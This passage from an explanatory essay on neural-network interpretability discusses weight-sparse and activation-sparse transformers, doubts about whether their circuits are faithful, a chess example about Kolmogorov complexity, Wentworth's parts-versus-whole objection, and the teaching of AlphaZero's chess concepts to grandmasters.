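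Engineers can train networks to have readable parts instead of searching for such parts after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

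They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. To remove a node, such as a neuron, they fixed it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

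One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

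Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and the model closes two brackets only if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness. This supports Meaning better than a plausible label on a neuron would, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had yet observed.

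Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a difficulty in 2026.

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most advanced models. They suggest using sparse models to look for patterns that also occur in ordinary networks, or training a sparse model alongside an existing model to translate the existing model's activations. In early tests, changing the "quotation type" signal in the sparse model and translating the change back made an ordinary model more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

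Quotation marks are also much simpler than most of what safety researchers want to understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post of the same title (2025), asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

### Does sparsity always help?

Follow-up work has given mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike weights in ordinary models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues and presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had warned that fixing nodes at their averages is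 an imperfect test. The search favors any small circuit that performs the task once the other nodes are fixed, and the full model may perform it differently.

Removing weights after training is not enough either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but its circuits slightly larger at the same accuracy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training existing models with a penalty on attention connections and obtained much simpler circuits, although it cautions against treating them as complete explanations.

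In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the active neurons rather than the weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that reached the same prediction loss with an eighth as many neurons. Guessing would score 50%. An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67%, so width alone did not explain the improvement.

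The circuits were also small. For the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" with 95% of the full model's probability. In 14 of 15 other examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached the same 95% threshold, and the median size was 12.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the copy blended about 150 neurons from the original. So two layers can compute nearly the same function even when the parts of one are much more readable than the parts of the other.

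### A short program that plays perfect chess

Even a very short description may be impossible to understand in any useful sense. A short program could play chess perfectly if it had unlimited time. It would list every possible game, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, giving every earlier position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. Anyone can understand this procedure, but no computer could ever complete the list, because the number of possible move sequences grows too quickly, from 20 after one move to 400 after two and 8,902 after three.

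Someone with the finished table of best moves might ask why it lists giving up a queen. The program is a complete answer in one sense, but it doesn't show them what is good about the move. To check that the move is best, they would have to go through the part of the table that follows from it.

The usual measure of an object's complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Consider a table of best chess moves. When several moves are equally good, always listing the first in alphabetical order keeps the table's Kolmogorov complexity tiny, while picking one at random makes it enormous, because the program has to include all the random choices. A chess player would find the two tables equally hard to understand.

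A trained network cannot work exactly like this program, because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do before choosing a move. It needs shortcuts that avoid searching every game, and these are more likely to resemble the patterns that people learn. Still, the example shows that we should judge a description by how much work it takes to get from it to the answer we want, as well as by its length.

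### Understandable parts in a confusing whole

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that understanding the parts of a system may not be enough to understand the whole. He understands how transistors work, how engineers connect them to make a processor, how a programming language runs on it, and how to write and train a neural network in that language, yet he does not know what happens inside the trained network. Dividing the network into thousands of small circuits and assigning a researcher to each might therefore leave the hardest task undone.

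Defenders of this approach argue that people might understand networks by combining understandable parts, as they do with large systems such as the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. However, programmers deliberately divide Linux into parts that they can work on separately, whereas training does not divide a network to make it easier to understand. Even carefully organised software contains flaws that its developers overlook for years.

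Parameter decomposition addresses part of this problem. If the pieces pass the removal test, we can combine those needed for one text with those needed for another, and the combined set will still handle both texts. The separate explanations are then compatible, but someone still has to understand thousands of interactions among the combined pieces. Wentworth's objection is weakest for circuits like the one for quotation marks, which has only nine connections, few enough to consider all at once.

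### Learning concepts from AlphaZero

A network's parts could also be simple and well organised but correspond to concepts that people do not have. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision, so nothing in its training required it to use human ideas about the game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They selected positions that illustrate each concept, and the grandmasters became better at solving these positions after studying the concepts. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

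This is encouraging for Meaning, because it suggests that a concept can be understandable without already being familiar. Mathematicians and physicists also learn concepts that once had no names, and the Pizza algorithm was unfamiliar until researchers found it in a network. But the study had only four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, and chess gave them a clear way to check whether a move was good. Someone trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from a language model may have no such check. A player can also find the right move in a set of positions without being able to explain the idea behind it.
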